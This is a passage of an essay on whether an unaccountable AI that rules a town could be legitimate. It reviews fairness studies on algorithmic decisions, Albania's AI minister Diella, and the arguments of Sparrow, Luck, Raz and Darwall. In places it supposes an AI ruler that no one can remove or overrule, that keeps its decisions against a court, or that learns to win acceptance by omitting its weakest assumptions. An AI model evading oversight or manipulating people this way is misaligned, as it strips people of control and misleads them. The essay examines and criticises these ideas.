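Everyone in the town would know from the start that the ruler's replies came from a machine. If the label effect were only disappointment at discovering this after liking a reply, it would not occur there. But people might still feel less heard, either because they think a machine is less competent or because they think it can't care about them.

Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness accounted for more than half of the fairness gap in the bail experiment. If the ruler is as good as the example assumes, these doubts should fade as residents see that its decisions work out and its replies take account of the facts. Some evidence also suggests that the AI label matters less after longer contact. The review of third-party evaluators describes an experiment in which people benefited emotionally from a 25-minute conversation whether they thought they were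 talking to an AI or a human.

The belief that a machine doesn't care is harder to change, because a good record doesn't refute it. A resident could agree that the ruler had never misunderstood her and still think no one had understood her. Her friends and family would also listen to her, so she wouldn't forget how being heard by a person differs from being heard by a machine. Wenger and colleagues' participants kept choosing humans more often than not, even though they found the AI's replies better.

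The advantages of low expectations would probably fade as well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ruler's replies make people feel 0.8 points more heard than a typical official's do, that the machine label subtracts 0.5, and that pleasant surprise adds 0.3. The ruler starts with a lead of 0.6. If the label's effect shrinks to 0.2 after ten years and the surprise wears off completely, the lead is still 0.6, and people feel no more heard than they did at the start.

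The penalty would probably shrink but not disappear. How much remained would depend on how many residents wanted a listener who cared rather than one who understood. Understanding may be enough for most everyday requests, such as a building permit. It seems less likely to satisfy the woman with the dying father, who might want whoever turned her down to be sorry about it.

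## From machine decisions in public offices to a machine that rules

If a human official coldly refused the woman with the dying father, she could complain about him, and in an ordinary town she could vote against the council that employed him. Like the people Tyler interviewed in Chicago, nearly everyone in the experiments so far had courts, elections or other employers to turn to. The respectful ruler has nothing above it, so people's acceptance of a single machine decision may be weak evidence that they would accept a machine that rules.

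### Borrowed legitimacy

People in democracies accept many decisions that they cannot change. A parent whose child loses a lottery for a school place usually cannot appeal, but she and other parents could campaign to replace the lottery. She may be trusting the system that runs the lottery more than the lottery itself. If so, part of the lottery's legitimacy comes from people's control over that system.

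Experiments that compare a human with a machine can't measure how much legitimacy either one borrows. Suppose people's ratings of a decision are the sum of what they think of the decision-maker and what the surrounding institutions add:

rating of the human's decision = h + b

rating of the machine's decision = m + b

The two ratings differ by h − m, whatever the value of b, the part borrowed from institutions. But the respectful ruler has no institutions to borrow from, so its rating would be m alone. Suppose a machine scores 4.6 on a seven-point scale where 4 is neutral. If b is 0.2, the machine would score 4.4 without the institutions and still seem somewhat fair. If b is 1.5, it would score 3.1, and most people would probably call it unfair.

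The borrowed part could also be negative. People who think their government is corrupt may give lower ratings to anything it runs, including its software. And b may differ between humans and machines, since people might care more about being able to abolish a system when they don't understand it.

Perhaps people accept courts and lotteries out of habit. In that case, they could also accept a long-established AI out of habit. An experiment could describe the same school-admissions algorithm to everyone and tell a random half that parents can vote to scrap it next year. The difference in ratings between the two groups would be an estimate of b.

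### Police patrols, school places and refugees

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) came closer than most researchers to describing an uncontrolled machine. They asked 1,598 Americans to rate the fairness of three government procedures: sending police to areas at risk of violent crime, admitting pupils to a school based on their chances of graduating, and placing refugees where they were likely to find work.

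Each participant read about one of four ways of deciding: a human decided alone, a human always did his own analysis alongside the computer's, a human usually relied on the computer and only sometimes checked it, or the computer made a final decision no human could override. Participants didn't learn how any case turned out.

| Who decides (fairness on a 7-point scale) | All three | Policing | School | Refugees |
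|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 |
| Human and computer both analyse every case | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 |
| Human usually relies on the computer | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 |
| Computer alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 |

The computer scored lowest, but only a quarter of a point below the human, or about 0.16 standard deviations using the spread of ratings that Hermstrüwer and Langenbach assume in their calculations. It also stayed on the fair side of the scale in every scenario. People evidently don't consider a machine decision unfair just because no official can reverse it.

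Doubts about accuracy don't seem to explain the gap. Participants rated the computer about as accurate as the human (4.83 versus 4.90), and the gap remained when the researchers held accuracy ratings constant. By contrast, such doubts accounted for more than a quarter of the gap in the bail experiment by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia. If Hermstrüwer and Langenbach are right, everyone could believe that the respectful ruler decides well and still accept it a little less because it is a machine.

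In policing, the gap between human and computer disappeared because the human scored badly. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that repeated abuses, such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020, had reduced people's trust in police officers. As in the studies by Claudy and colleagues, the machine compared better when people thought poorly of the human.

None of this measures b. The participants read that no human could override the computer's decision, but voters could still make a city stop using the software. They also rated a procedure they would probably never face. (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach did ask whether people would want the procedure if it affected them personally, and the answers hardly differed from those about the public in general.)

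### What specific reasons add

The follow-up is about giving reasons. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, showed 4,250 people, chosen to match the German population, three letters in which a public body refuses a request. An asylum seeker can't move to a centre near his sister, a mother doesn't get a bilingual daycare place for her daughter, and a graduate doesn't get into a psychology master's programme. Each letter either had an official's signature or stated that the decision was fully automated.

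Some letters gave no reason. Others cited only "applicable regulations", stated the general rule, or stated the rule and added a detail about the applicant's case. That detail was either the cause of the refusal, for instance that the daycare centres the mother had chosen were full, or what would have changed the result, such as applying to centres further away.

| Reason given in the letter | Gain in fairness over no reason, human decision (7-point scale) | Gain, automated decision |
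|---|---|---|
| Reference to regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Rule, and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Rule, and the cause of the refusal | 0.82 | 1.22 |

The automated decision scored 0.58 points lower than the human one when the letter gave no reasons, and 0.17 points lower when it named the cause. Naming the cause nearly closed the gap in the university case but left about a quarter of a point in the daycare case.

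Henning and Langenbach estimate that an automated refusal that gave a reason scored much higher, by about 0.64 points, than an official's refusal that gave none. The respectful ruler explains itself to everybody, so it could score higher than a human council that explains little, even among people who would rather have a human decide.

But a full daycare centre is a simple reason that is hard to dispute. Henning and Langenbach say it remains an open question how explanations would work in contested decisions that call for discretion. The hospital closure is such a decision. The ruler can tell the woman with the dying father that it would have kept the hospital open if the larger one had been two hours away, but she can't change the distance, and she may think forty minutes is already too far.

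### When a human barely checks

Careful human attention does not seem to be all that people want, since even a cursory human review can satisfy them. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, ran two experiments in which 7,651 participants judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. When a human reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, participants on average thought the procedure was as fair as one with a human alone, even if the review was minimal. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, also found that people rated AI judges as less fair but saw little difference between human judges and humans working with AI.

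This could be evidence of borrowed legitimacy on a small scale. A judge who spends two minutes on a file adds little thought to it, but she *could* reject the recommendation, and someone can hold her responsible if she doesn't. Perhaps that possibility reassures people. Or they may assume a judge would notice anything badly wrong, in which case they care about accuracy and overrate brief checks.

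Chen and colleagues worry about "human-washing", in which officials use a nominal human reviewer to make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. The respectful ruler's founders might be tempted to do the same by appointing a mayor to sign every decision and greet people at the hearings. If the mayor could refuse to sign, the AI would no longer be beyond control. If she couldn't, the town's acceptance would rest on a false belief about who was in charge.

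The reassurance closed the whole gap for White and conservative participants but only part of it for Black liberals. This may be because people who distrust the courts have less reason to feel safer when a judge reviews the algorithm's work.

### Being consulted by a government that nobody can vote out

To see how people react when b is small, we need to study people who can't remove their rulers, such as citizens of China. The central government invites them to comment on draft laws through online portals, but they can't vote it out.

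In a survey experiment reported in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, Truex (2017) showed a random group of Chinese internet users the new portals of the National People's Congress, the national legislature. These people reported greater satisfaction with the regime and felt more strongly that the government was responsive. The gains were limited to less educated people who were otherwise excluded from politics.

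This is the best evidence here that inviting people to speak can win their favour even when they have no power to remove the authority. Courtesy doesn't explain that favour, because the portals offer hardly any. According to the Wilson Center, commenters type a short reaction that only the receiving officials see. The respectful ruler would answer each person, so its hearings might please people more. The limit on who benefited is less encouraging, because if better-educated citizens see that a consultation gives them no power, a well-educated town might not be grateful for hearings at all.

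The portals may still give people some influence. La Vie des idées (2026), a French online review, describes research by Truex and others finding that consultation measurably affects Chinese policy and that organised groups can sway officials within narrow limits. According to the same research, the government consults people to stay authoritarian, because consultation lets it collect information and defuse trouble without giving up control. *Giving the people a voice?* draws a similar conclusion from two local experiments, a deliberative poll in the township of Zeguo and a township election in Ya'an. So a defender of the control model could again say that people were responding to a little informational influence.

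The comparison with the respectful ruler is imperfect in other ways. People whose government punishes critics may tell a survey that they are satisfied when they aren't. This should affect both groups in Truex's experiment, so it should distort the difference between them less than the overall level of reported satisfaction. Chinese officials also decide what people may discuss. The Diplomat's *The Rise and Fall of Democracy With Chinese Characteristics* (2022) notes that politically sensitive subjects are off limits and that officials who feel threatened can obstruct the process. The ruler would let residents raise anything, including whether it should rule. That would make its hearings more respectful, but it would also give people regular occasions to complain about having no vote.

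Finally, someone can be pleased that a regime has started to listen and still think that it should hold elections.

### Whether the same rule works better when people have voted for it

A democracy and a benevolent ruler might adopt the same rule. If people follow a rule more faithfully when they have voted for it, the ruler will get less compliance than the democracy, and good decisions can't make up the difference.

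That is hard to study in real towns, because towns that vote for a rule usually like it already. Suppose half of all people support a rule. Supporters follow it 80 percent of the time and opponents 40 percent, no matter who introduced it. If someone imposes the rule on a random town, people there follow it 60 percent of the time on average. But if a town votes the rule in and 75 percent of its residents support it, people there follow it 70 percent of the time. Voting seems to raise compliance by 10 percentage points, although it has changed nobody's behaviour.

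Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, avoided this problem in a laboratory experiment. Participants played a game in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate, then voted on a policy that penalised selfish play. In some groups, the computer ignored the votes and decided at random whether to impose the policy. Participants knew whether the votes or the computer had decided. The researchers knew how everybody had voted, so they could compare people who had voted the same way. The policy increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

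*The Democracy Effect* reports a later check that corrects for selection by weighting supporters and opponents by their shares of all participants. In the example above, this would bring the 70 percent back down to 60. The effect of voting remained in the 2010 data after this correction, but it didn't appear in another experiment, in which people did real work and their pay didn't depend on anyone else's effort.

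One way to reconcile these results is that a vote shows people what others are likely to do. A resident who saves water in a drought gains little if her neighbours keep filling their pools, so it helps her to know that most of them voted for the hosepipe ban. She doesn't need that reassurance to wear a seat belt, which protects her whatever they do. If this is the explanation, the ruler could get much of the benefit of a vote by holding a non-binding poll and publishing the result. But the poll would fail if people cooperate because they chose the rule themselves.

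The participants under an imposed policy had also just cast votes that the computer ignored. Annoyance at this may have made some of them cooperate less, much as people can resent a hearing that has no effect on the decision. The experiment measured cooperation in a game, so it doesn't show whether people thought the computer had any right to impose a policy.

### People who expect authorities to be obeyed

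Some people don't mind a boss who can't be questioned. Psychologists use the term *power distance* for how much people prefer an autocratic authority to a consultative one. People low in power distance think subordinates should be able to disagree with and criticise those in charge, while people high in it dislike this.

Tyler, Lind and Huo (2000), in *Cultural Values and Authority Relations*, give a reason to doubt that these people would be the ruler's natural supporters. In four studies, they asked students and employees about a real dispute, either one that an authority had handled or one with the authority itself. They measured how much people's reactions depended on the outcome and how much on treatment, meaning neutrality, trustworthiness and respect for rights. In the two studies of employees, the reaction measured was how willing people were to accept a supervisor's decision.

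| Employees | Weight given to the outcome | Weight given to treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong and Germany, low power distance | .23 | .66 |
| Hong Kong and Germany, high power distance | .44 | .40 |
| United States, low power distance | .22 | .71 |
| United States, high power distance | .59 | .31 |

These weights are standardised coefficients, so they give a rough estimate of how people would respond to a decision that is one standard deviation worse for them but comes with treatment that is one standard deviation better. This is roughly what the ruler offers someone who loses the hospital. Willingness to accept the decision should rise by 0.49 standard deviations (0.71 − 0.22) among Americans low in power distance and fall by 0.28 (0.31 − 0.59) among those high in it.

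The ruler's courtesy would therefore work best on people who believe that authorities should consult their subordinates and tolerate criticism, who also seem the most likely to object to a ruler they can't remove. People who accept great power more easily would mind the ruler's position less, but they would judge the ruler by what it gave them. A deferential resident might resent the closure without ever questioning the AI's right to decide, while her egalitarian neighbour might find the AI's rule intolerable even if the closure seemed fair. A survey with only the question "Do you accept the ruler?" would not distinguish between these complaints.

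Tyler and colleagues suggest that people high in power distance would respond better to procedures that let the authority impose a result, such as arbitration, and that show respect for the authority's position. A formal announcement might work better for these residents than a long personal conversation. But a town has people both high and low in power distance, and Tyler and colleagues doubt that any one procedure would fully satisfy both sides in a dispute between the two groups.

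In the American study, how much treatment mattered seemed to depend on whether employees believed that subordinates should be loyal and obey. Whether they liked hierarchy or autocratic leadership had no detectable effect. Employees who valued obedience less also identified more with their organisation, as the relational model would predict.

The findings call for some caution because Tyler and colleagues describe their measures of power distance as weak, and much of the data comes from surveys they had already used to support the relational model. The people in charge were professors, supervisors and other third parties, whose decisions may also have borrowed legitimacy.

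### Asking people whether an AI should govern

Some surveys have measured support for machine government directly, and the results depend heavily on the wording of the question. In the 2019 *European Tech Insights* survey, by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain, about 25 percent of Europeans favoured letting an AI make important decisions about the running of their country. In the 2021 survey, 51 percent favoured reducing the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an AI. Support was 66 percent in Spain, while 69 percent of people in Britain were against.

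The two surveys don't show that support for AI government doubled in two years, because their questions differed. The later question offered people fewer politicians as well as an AI, so anyone fed up with parliament had a reason to say yes. It also kept a parliament whose human members could outvote the AI and be replaced by voters. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, and people who have used such systems for several years may answer differently now.

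*Who is the fairest of them all?* surveyed 958 people representative of Dutch adults, and most assumed that automated decision-making by AI is fairer than decisions by humans. Yet the Germans in Henning and Langenbach's experiment thought a particular refusal less fair when a machine had made it. The two countries may differ, but the studies also asked different questions. People asked about AI in general may picture a calculation free of favouritism, while people who read a refusal letter picture a mother without a daycare place.

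Answers like these can show that people don't find government by AI unthinkable and that many of them are unhappy with politicians, but not how people would react after the AI had closed their hospital. To measure support for the respectful ruler, the question would have to be something like "Should an AI make the final decisions for your town if nobody could ever overrule or remove it?" Even then, someone who said yes could take it back the next day without consequence, which she couldn't do under the ruler.

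### Albania's AI minister

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI a government title. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that a virtual minister called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had started as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Rama said that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption, but the government gave no details of how humans would supervise it or what would stop them from manipulating it.

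Rama argued that Diella would be neutral. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) quotes him as telling the *New York Times* that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. He called Albania "a country of cousins", where perfectly fair dealings are hard to achieve.

Humans held the power, however. Rama created the post and filled it, and he answered to a parliament that voters had elected a few months earlier. Courts also had power over Diella. Anila Bisha, the actress whose face and voice the government used for Diella, sued it and Rama for a million euros, because she had agreed to appear only as the assistant on e-Albania. Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»* reports that her contract ended on 31 December 2025 and that a government spokeswoman called the lawsuit nonsense but welcomed a ruling. In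 early 2026 an administrative court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but let the case go ahead. Because a court could still suspend Diella, it is very different from a ruler that respects people who have no control over it.

Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that on 25 September 2026, a year after Diella's appointment, Rama told the United Nations General Assembly that Albania had created Diella to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable. It is still unclear how much of the tendering Diella decides. In April 2026, Hasanaliaj asked in *Albania's AI Turn* who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions.

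Some Albanians who distrusted their government also distrusted its software. Reporter.gr quotes social media users who predicted that in Albania even Diella would be corrupt and that the stealing would go on. Sula (2026), in *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, went further and alleged that Diella was a cover for a scheme to embezzle money. Whether or not that is true, b seems to have been negative for these critics, who judged the machine by the people behind it. An AI that answered to nobody would escape that suspicion only if it could convince people that nobody was behind it.

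## Whether feeling fairly ruled makes the rule legitimate

If the ruler overcame the kind of suspicion that Diella faced in Albania, and nearly everyone in the town came to think it was entitled to decide, it would have perceived legitimacy. Whether it also had normative legitimacy would depend on how it had won people over and whether anyone can rightly hold that much power without being accountable for it.

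### Fair treatment as a way of managing people

Some psychologists who study fair procedure worry about how authorities might use it. In 1985 Ron Cohen argued that because employers and employees have conflicting interests, an employer may offer employees a limited part in decisions as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment". MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because people's wish for voice and dignity helps a diverse society to cooperate, but also gives those in power an easy substitute for better outcomes.

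MacCoun describes a judge who used it that way. Lawyers had agreed on a settlement without their clients present, but one warned that his client might refuse it because she wanted a proper hearing. So the judge dressed as if for a trial and had her give her account from the witness stand, in a courtroom with no audience. She then agreed to the settlement. The ceremony had persuaded her to give up a real power, because she could have refused. The residents have no such power under the ruler, but they might have given one up in the same way when they agreed to install it.

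The experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley suggests that an authority could easily make people feel fairly treated by giving them a hearing after it had secretly made its decision. Students thought the procedure was fairer when they got a hearing, even though the experimenter had told them that their goal was final. If an authority hid that it had already decided, people would have even less reason to discount the hearing. The researchers thought that hiding a decision in this way might well be more common in real life than openly refusing to reconsider it.

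An authority could also stage a concession. If the ruler meant to close the hospital in September, it could announce that the hospital would close in March, listen to everybody and then postpone the closure by six months. Like the most satisfied students, residents would see a tentative decision soften after they spoke, even though they had no influence on it.

People sometimes recognize sham participation and resent it. Fox (1999), in *Psycholegal Scholarship's Contribution to False Consciousness About Injustice*, draws on Cohen's article to argue that this reaction is common in companies but generally absent in courts, where people think the decision-maker is neutral. Employees know what their boss stands to gain, but a ruler with no obvious interests of its own is more like a court, so residents who believe it is neutral could be less alert to manipulation.

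A persuasive AI makes the problem worse. A human official has limited time and mostly guesses what will calm people down. An AI that talks to every resident could compare thousands of hearings, learn that an apology calms one person and a chart calms another, and respond to each accordingly.

The AI could manipulate people without anyone intending it. Suppose its designers train it to leave residents satisfied after a hearing. If a full explanation of the closure satisfies 60 percent of them, and one that omits the shakiest assumption satisfies 75 percent, the training will favour the omission. If the AI can win acceptance for bad decisions as easily as for good ones, acceptance is no longer evidence that it rules well.

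Critics find this worry condescending because it implies that scholars understand people's interests better than the people themselves do. MacCoun takes the objection seriously and suggests that researchers can avoid it by comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it actually works, without judging whether the outcomes are just. If residents think that one hearing in five changes the ruler's decision, but only one in a hundred does, their acceptance rests partly on a mistake. If they know the true figure and accept the ruler anyway, it's much harder to say that the ruler has fooled them.

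Even well-informed people might accept a rule for poor reasons. MacCoun cites research on "system justification", the tendency to see existing arrangements as legitimate, in which disadvantaged people readily accepted empty explanations for their position. Fox objects more generally to going from finding that people care about procedure to advising them to care about it more than about results. Tyler himself says that his model doesn't address whether people ought to defer to legal authorities.

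In the case most favourable to the ruler, it has misled nobody and the residents know exactly how little influence they have. If they still accept its rule, can anyone object?

### Sparrow's argument that a kind ruler is still a master

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, objects that people ruled by a benevolent superintelligent AI would be unfree, just as a pet with a kind owner is still a pet. His title is a reply to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky, who said in 1970 that computers might keep us as pets "if we're lucky".

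His argument relies on Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On a more familiar view, a person is free as long as nobody stops her from doing what she wants. Republicans think she is free only if nobody *could* stop her at will. Applied to the town, the argument runs:

1. A person is free only if nobody dominates her.
2. Someone dominates her if they have the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in her choices, even if they never use it.
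3. Power over people is arbitrary unless they can make it follow their interests as they themselves judge them.
4. The residents can't make the ruler do anything.
5. So the ruler dominates the residents, and they are not free.

A power can affect how people behave even if it is never used. The second premise may seem too strict if we overlook this and count only what people are actually stopped from doing. An employee whose boss could sack her on a whim may watch what she says at lunch for years, even if he never sacks anybody. Sparrow points out that many women and employees know such relationships well. The person with less power has to keep guessing what the other wants, and finds it harder to make plans.

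Benevolence doesn't help because of the third premise. Sparrow writes that republicanism requires power to be "hostage to reason". A government must listen to reasons and justify itself in terms that citizens accept, and it must lose its power to act if they remain unconvinced. The ultimate check on it is citizens' ability to overthrow it. The respectful ruler listens and explains better than any human government, but it will close the hospital whether or not it has convinced anyone.

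Sparrow considers an AI that is certain never to want to harm people. He thinks it would still dominate them, because it *could* harm them if it wanted to. They would be free only if its design made it unable to act against their interests, and he doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence.

Even that might not satisfy the third premise, which concerns people's interests as they judge them. A ruler unable to act against the residents' interests as *it* understood them could still overrule the woman who wants her father to die close to home. Sparrow sees a related danger, that a machine's fixed idea of our interests might come to differ from our own.

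The argument is weaker on how domination feels. Pettit proposes an "eyeball test", in which free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or deference. Sparrow says that we would fail this test with a superintelligence and would try to please it, as dogs and cats please us. But residents who had criticised the ruler for twenty years without bad consequences might feel no need to please it.

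Sparrow notes that the test assumes people perceive their relationships accurately. Psychological research gives reason to doubt this, since students with no control over their goal felt more in control after a hearing. A republican should therefore say that the ruler dominates even contented residents, and base this on the definition of domination rather than on how the residents feel.

A defender of the ruler could reply that people in the town were already dominated before the ruler came, when landlords bullied tenants and husbands controlled their wives' money. If the ruler ended all this, residents might have exchanged many petty masters for one considerate one. Pettit allows that domination comes in degrees, so the total amount of domination might have fallen.

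But the exchange is less favourable than it looks, because the tenant's freedom from her landlord would depend on the ruler's goodwill. A tenant with a bad landlord could perhaps go to court, campaign for a better law or move to another street. The ruler would protect her only as long as it chose to, and she would have nowhere to go if it stopped.

### Luck's comparison with God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, tests Sparrow's argument by putting God in place of the AI. Even if God were good, nobody could control how God interfered in their lives, remove God from power or look God in the eye as an equal. So if the argument shows that we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist, it seems to show the same about God. Anyone who wants God to exist, including an atheist, has to reject one of the argument's premises.

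Luck looks for a difference between AI and God that would stop the argument from applying to God, and finds none. For example, Sparrow questions whether an AI incapable of unfriendly desires would be a genuine agent, but philosophers who think God is incapable of immoral desires don't usually conclude that God isn't an agent. Luck adds that Pettit once wondered whether only "god-like" or "machine-like" creatures could sustain a state without domination, though Pettit may only have been stressing how hard it is for humans.

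Luck then rejects the assumption that we should want to be completely free. He imagines a future in which technology makes humans so decadent and fearful that they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their comfort. An AI that can never act against human interests fails to prevent the slaughter, but one that can act against them stops it. Luck argues that the future with the second AI is better, even though that AI dominates us. He thinks we should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as we can have while still allowing someone to interfere when that is right.

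Luck argues that domination by a friendly AI can be worth accepting, without denying that it is domination. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which we should agree to become an AI's pets, although he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. They mainly disagree about how much freedom is worth, and comparing AI with God doesn't settle that. A believer might think that God's existence is worth a loss of freedom because God offers eternal life. The ruler offers the town a much smaller benefit, a better hospital forty minutes' drive away.

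Luck's example also supports much less power than the ruler has. His AI protects outsiders from an atrocity, whereas the hospital dispute is about how a town should run its own services. To prevent an attack on the neighbours, a guardian would need only the power to block it, not the power to set bus timetables or close maternity wards.

His other example is parenting. He cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some power to dominate their children because removing it entirely would make the intimate care children need impossible. But Gheaus wants parents to raise children under the least dominating arrangement that meets the children's needs. By that standard, a town shouldn't accept a permanent ruler if one it could dismiss would run the hospitals nearly as well. By the earlier calculation, the power to dismiss a ruler might even improve results while people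 were unsure about the ruler. Luck agrees that the comparison with children is limited, since adults aren't vulnerable in the same way.

A more serious difficulty is that Luck defines God as good, while a town would have to find out whether its ruler was good. Luck isn't confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power.

Even if the residents ought to be glad to have the ruler, it might have no right to command them. A village could be glad that a strong stranger had settled nearby and scared off the bandits, and still not owe him obedience.

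### Raz's case for obeying whoever decides better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason why people might owe the ruler obedience. In *The Problem of Authority*, he asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. His answer, the "service conception", is that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. Someone has authority over a person if that person would follow those reasons better by obeying than by deciding for herself.

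The residents already have reasons to care whether their neighbours survive heart attacks. If the ruler knows better than the residents how to save those neighbours, its orders help the residents act on those reasons. In the hospital case, obeying might mean paying a tax for more ambulances and not occupying the old building to keep it open.

Raz thinks that an order from a legitimate authority should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons, whereas advice should only be added to it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the nurse faces 100 yes-or-no questions about medical care and the ruler gets 95 of them right. She disagrees with it about ten and is right about two of those. If she always obeys, she acts correctly 95 times. If she reconsiders each order and follows her own judgement whenever they disagree, she gains two cases but loses eight, so she acts correctly only 89 times.

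On this account, neither the residents' acceptance of the ruler nor their control over it matters in itself, so the ruler could have authority over people who all reject it and lack authority over people who adore it. A defender of Raz could add that democratic governments need the same justification, since it would be strange to have a duty to obey a vote that predictably led to needless deaths.

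The service conception still doesn't give the ruler a general right to rule, because an authority's claim depends on the person and the subject. The ruler may know more than the nurse about ambulance times but less about how to calm a frightened patient, so it could have authority over her only on ambulance times. The respectful ruler makes the final decision on everything, which is more authority than its expertise could justify.

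Raz also limits authority to matters on which deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. An AI might pick better husbands than people pick for themselves, but few would want it to arrange their marriages. Getting the right answer is plainly what matters when estimating how many lives a larger hospital would save. But it seems more like the dying person's own decision whether to die near home among friends or far away with a better chance of treatment, and the closure partly makes that decision for her.

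It is less clear whether the exception covers a town's decisions about its shared life. If it is better for a community to govern itself somewhat badly than to be governed well by someone else, the ruler loses most of its authority over politics. A defender of the ruler can reply that nobody in a town of ten thousand decides for herself. A resident who loses a vote has to live with other people's choice, which may be no closer to her own than the ruler's.

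A critic would answer that she helped to make the choice, and that running the town with the other residents is part of what makes it hers. Raz's theory needs a view on which side is right, and the ruler's skill at medicine can't settle the matter. Someone must also decide which questions belong to the residents. If the ruler decides, they keep their independence only where it agrees that they should.

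According to Raz, people must also be able to know that an authority meets these conditions. A good ruler that residents can't distinguish from a clever bad one would therefore lack authority over them, however well it decides. Without the independent evaluators and open archives discussed earlier, the ruler might not be legitimate even under a theory that doesn't require people to have any control over it.

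Others doubt that deciding better can justify so much obedience. Quigley argues that obeying out of a habit people can still break is likely to lead to better outcomes than treating orders as final. Suppose one of the ruler's mistakes is obvious, such as sending the nurse's ambulance over a bridge that collapsed that morning. If she ignores that order and obeys the rest, she acts correctly 96 times out of 100 rather than 95. If Quigley is right, Raz's own reasoning leaves the residents free to disobey when an error is obvious.

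Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, rejects Raz's test altogether. He argues that it can't justify accepting someone as an authority or show that a state is legitimate. Fishermen who ignore a tide table may run aground, but they have no duty to follow it. Perhaps the residents would likewise be foolish to ignore the ruler but have no duty to obey it.

### Whether respect without accountability contradicts itself

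In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2011) argues that Raz's test leaves out whether people have to answer to the person said to have authority over them. He thinks the benefits of obeying someone are the wrong kind of reason for saying that they have authority. A woman might save more money if she always did what her brother told her, but that doesn't entitle him to be indignant when she buys a boat. Having authority over her means being someone she has to answer to, and he doesn't gain that standing by giving good advice.

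A defender of Raz can point to cases where usefulness seems to create a duty. If a passer-by starts directing traffic after a crash, a driver who ignores her and blocks the ambulance has done something wrong, even though nobody appointed her. Similarly, residents who occupied the old hospital and delayed the new service might wrong the patients who needed it. But then the patients are the ones who can complain. The ruler has told the residents what they owe each other, and it's not obvious that they owe the ruler anything.

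In Darwall's wider theory, someone who makes a rightful demand of another person treats her as able to recognise a reason and hold herself to it, and accepts that she can make demands in return. Respecting her therefore requires recognising that she is entitled to demand a justification, and being polite to her or looking after her interests is not enough.

In the relational model, respect means treatment that makes a person feel valued, and the respectful ruler can provide that. If Darwall is right about what respect is, people could feel fully respected and be mistaken, just as they could wrongly believe an authority was legitimate.

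The ruler justifies every decision to every person, but this may not amount to respect in Darwall's sense, because someone can give a justification as a favour. If the nurse is *entitled* to one, she must be able to object that the answer she got isn't good enough. The ruler then decides whether her objection is sound, so it is judging its own conduct. If being entitled to a justification requires that someone other than the ruler can judge the answer, a ruler that answers to nobody can't fully respect the people it rules.

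That conclusion may be too quick, because people can have moral rights that they can't enforce. A tyrant's prisoner is still entitled to demand an explanation, even if he can't get one. The ruler could recognise the same entitlement in the residents by admitting mistakes, apologising, accepting blame and trying to put things right. It would then be holding itself accountable, though nobody could force it to. Many parents treat their children this way, and few people think a parent's apology is worthless because the child couldn't have forced it.

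Still, a parent's power ends when the children grow up, and a good parent wants it to end. If the ruler could let a court overrule it and chose not to, its conduct would conflict with what it told the nurse. It would acknowledge her right to an adequate answer but remain the only judge of whether an answer was adequate.

The ruler might say that it also owes something to the patients, and that some of them would die because of a hostile court. That is a respectable reason, and the best one it has. But the ruler would also be judging for itself whether the danger is real. If its designers made it unable to share power, the fault would be theirs. Even if the ruler then respected the residents as far as it could, the arrangement they lived under would still not respect them.

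The ruler must also be capable of being accountable. Darwall's theory assumes that both parties can understand a demand and hold themselves to it. An AI that can do this belongs among those who owe each other justifications, and it can't claim to stand above them. If it can't, the residents may still have good reason to follow its guidance, as they do with the tide table, but it can't command them, and its courtesy isn't respect in Darwall's sense.

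A panel elected by the residents could bring the ruler closer to accountability without putting it under anyone's control. The panel would have access to the ruler's records and could publish a finding that the ruler's reasons were inadequate. The ruler would have to respond to each finding but could keep its decision. In the nurse's case, the panel could judge whether the ruler had answered her point about the flooded road, so that judgment would not be left to the ruler alone.

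Sparrow would still say the ruler dominated the town, since it could ignore the panel. On Raz's view, the panel would help residents know whether the ruler deserved obedience. It would also give them part of what Darwall thinks people are owed, because their complaints would no longer end with the ruler's verdict. But if the ruler kept rejecting the nurse's complaints after the panel upheld them, she would have good reason to doubt that the ruler recognised her right to an answer.
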